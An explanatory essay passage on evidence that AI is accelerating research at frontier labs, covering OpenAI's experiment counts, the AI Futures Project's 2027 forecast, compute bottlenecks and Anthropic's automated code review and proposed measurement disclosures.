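OpenAI has published more about how its researchers work than about how fast its models improve. Its number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. This measure is more useful than lines of code for studying bottlenecks, because running experiments is the step that compute limits.

The record is still ambiguous, because a company can run more experiments by using more compute or by making each experiment smaller. For example, a researcher who goes from ten experiments a month to 30 uses three times the compute if each one still takes 100 chip-hours. If the average falls to 33 chip-hours, she uses about the same compute as before and has learned to work with smaller experiments. OpenAI's compute has grown, so added compute explains at least part of the increase. Publishing the average size of an experiment along with the count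 would show how much.

Since OpenAI's agents did little high-level planning, people still had to decide which of the additional experiments to run. A reorganization of research around scarce compute would probably begin with those decisions. The agents' poor results on InnovationEval also suggest that people supplied much of the judgment behind the companies' faster progress.

### A forecast based on the acceleration

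The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published one interpretation of this evidence in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, 2026. All the contributing forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Before the update, the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost every task before 2028. Their main reason is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

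Such a large revision makes sense if the speedup surprised them, as it did other people who study it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If a doubling has already happened and better models speed up research further, the gains compound. Cotra says that naively extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year.

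The forecast is less certain if much of the acceleration came from buying research compute. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling the speed of software progress again would take 3.5 times as much labor if compute stays on its trend, or twice as much labor and compute. Software can supply the labor quickly, but a company can double its research compute within months only by outbidding other users or diverting chips from serving its customers. METR's finding that no bottleneck is likely in the next year supports the forecast for 2027 whether Anthropic avoids a compute shortage by redesigning its research or by buying more compute. The finding offers less support for the forecast for later years, when Anthropic may no longer be able to buy enough compute to avoid a shortage.

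### Total speed and the steps behind it

An index like AECI is useful for measuring the total speed of research because it tracks what research produces and requires no theory of how researchers produced it. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, experiments, training runs and human decisions together have not held the company to its earlier pace. That is evidence against the view that AI labor would make almost no difference while some steps remained slow. The result applies to well-specified tasks at one company over one year, and an index of benchmarks may miss abilities that are harder to test.

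If two companies doubled their pace of research through different internal changes, their AECI curves would look the same. One might predict the results of most experiments and run only a few. The other might run every experiment it used to run, but write the code in an hour instead of a week and buy enough chips to keep up. The second company would have removed a labor bottleneck without changing how its research depends on compute.

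Anthropic describes one step that it has reorganized. When Claude began writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck, so an automated reviewer now reads each proposed change before engineers can merge it. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. This shows that a company can quickly redesign a step limited by human labor. It is much weaker evidence about large experiments, because AI code review, unlike those experiments, takes little compute. Anthropic also says that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so the bottleneck has moved to a later step.

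Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute data could be used to test Tadepalli's claim that research compute has grown along with AI labor. To find out which steps changed, outsiders would also need to know how many experiments of each size the company runs for every improvement it adopts, and how long an improvement takes to go from idea to finished model. If Anthropic adopted twice as many improvements with the same number of near-frontier experiments, it would have reduced its dependence on those experiments. METR had access to internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each area, so Anthropic may already have much of the data this comparison requires.
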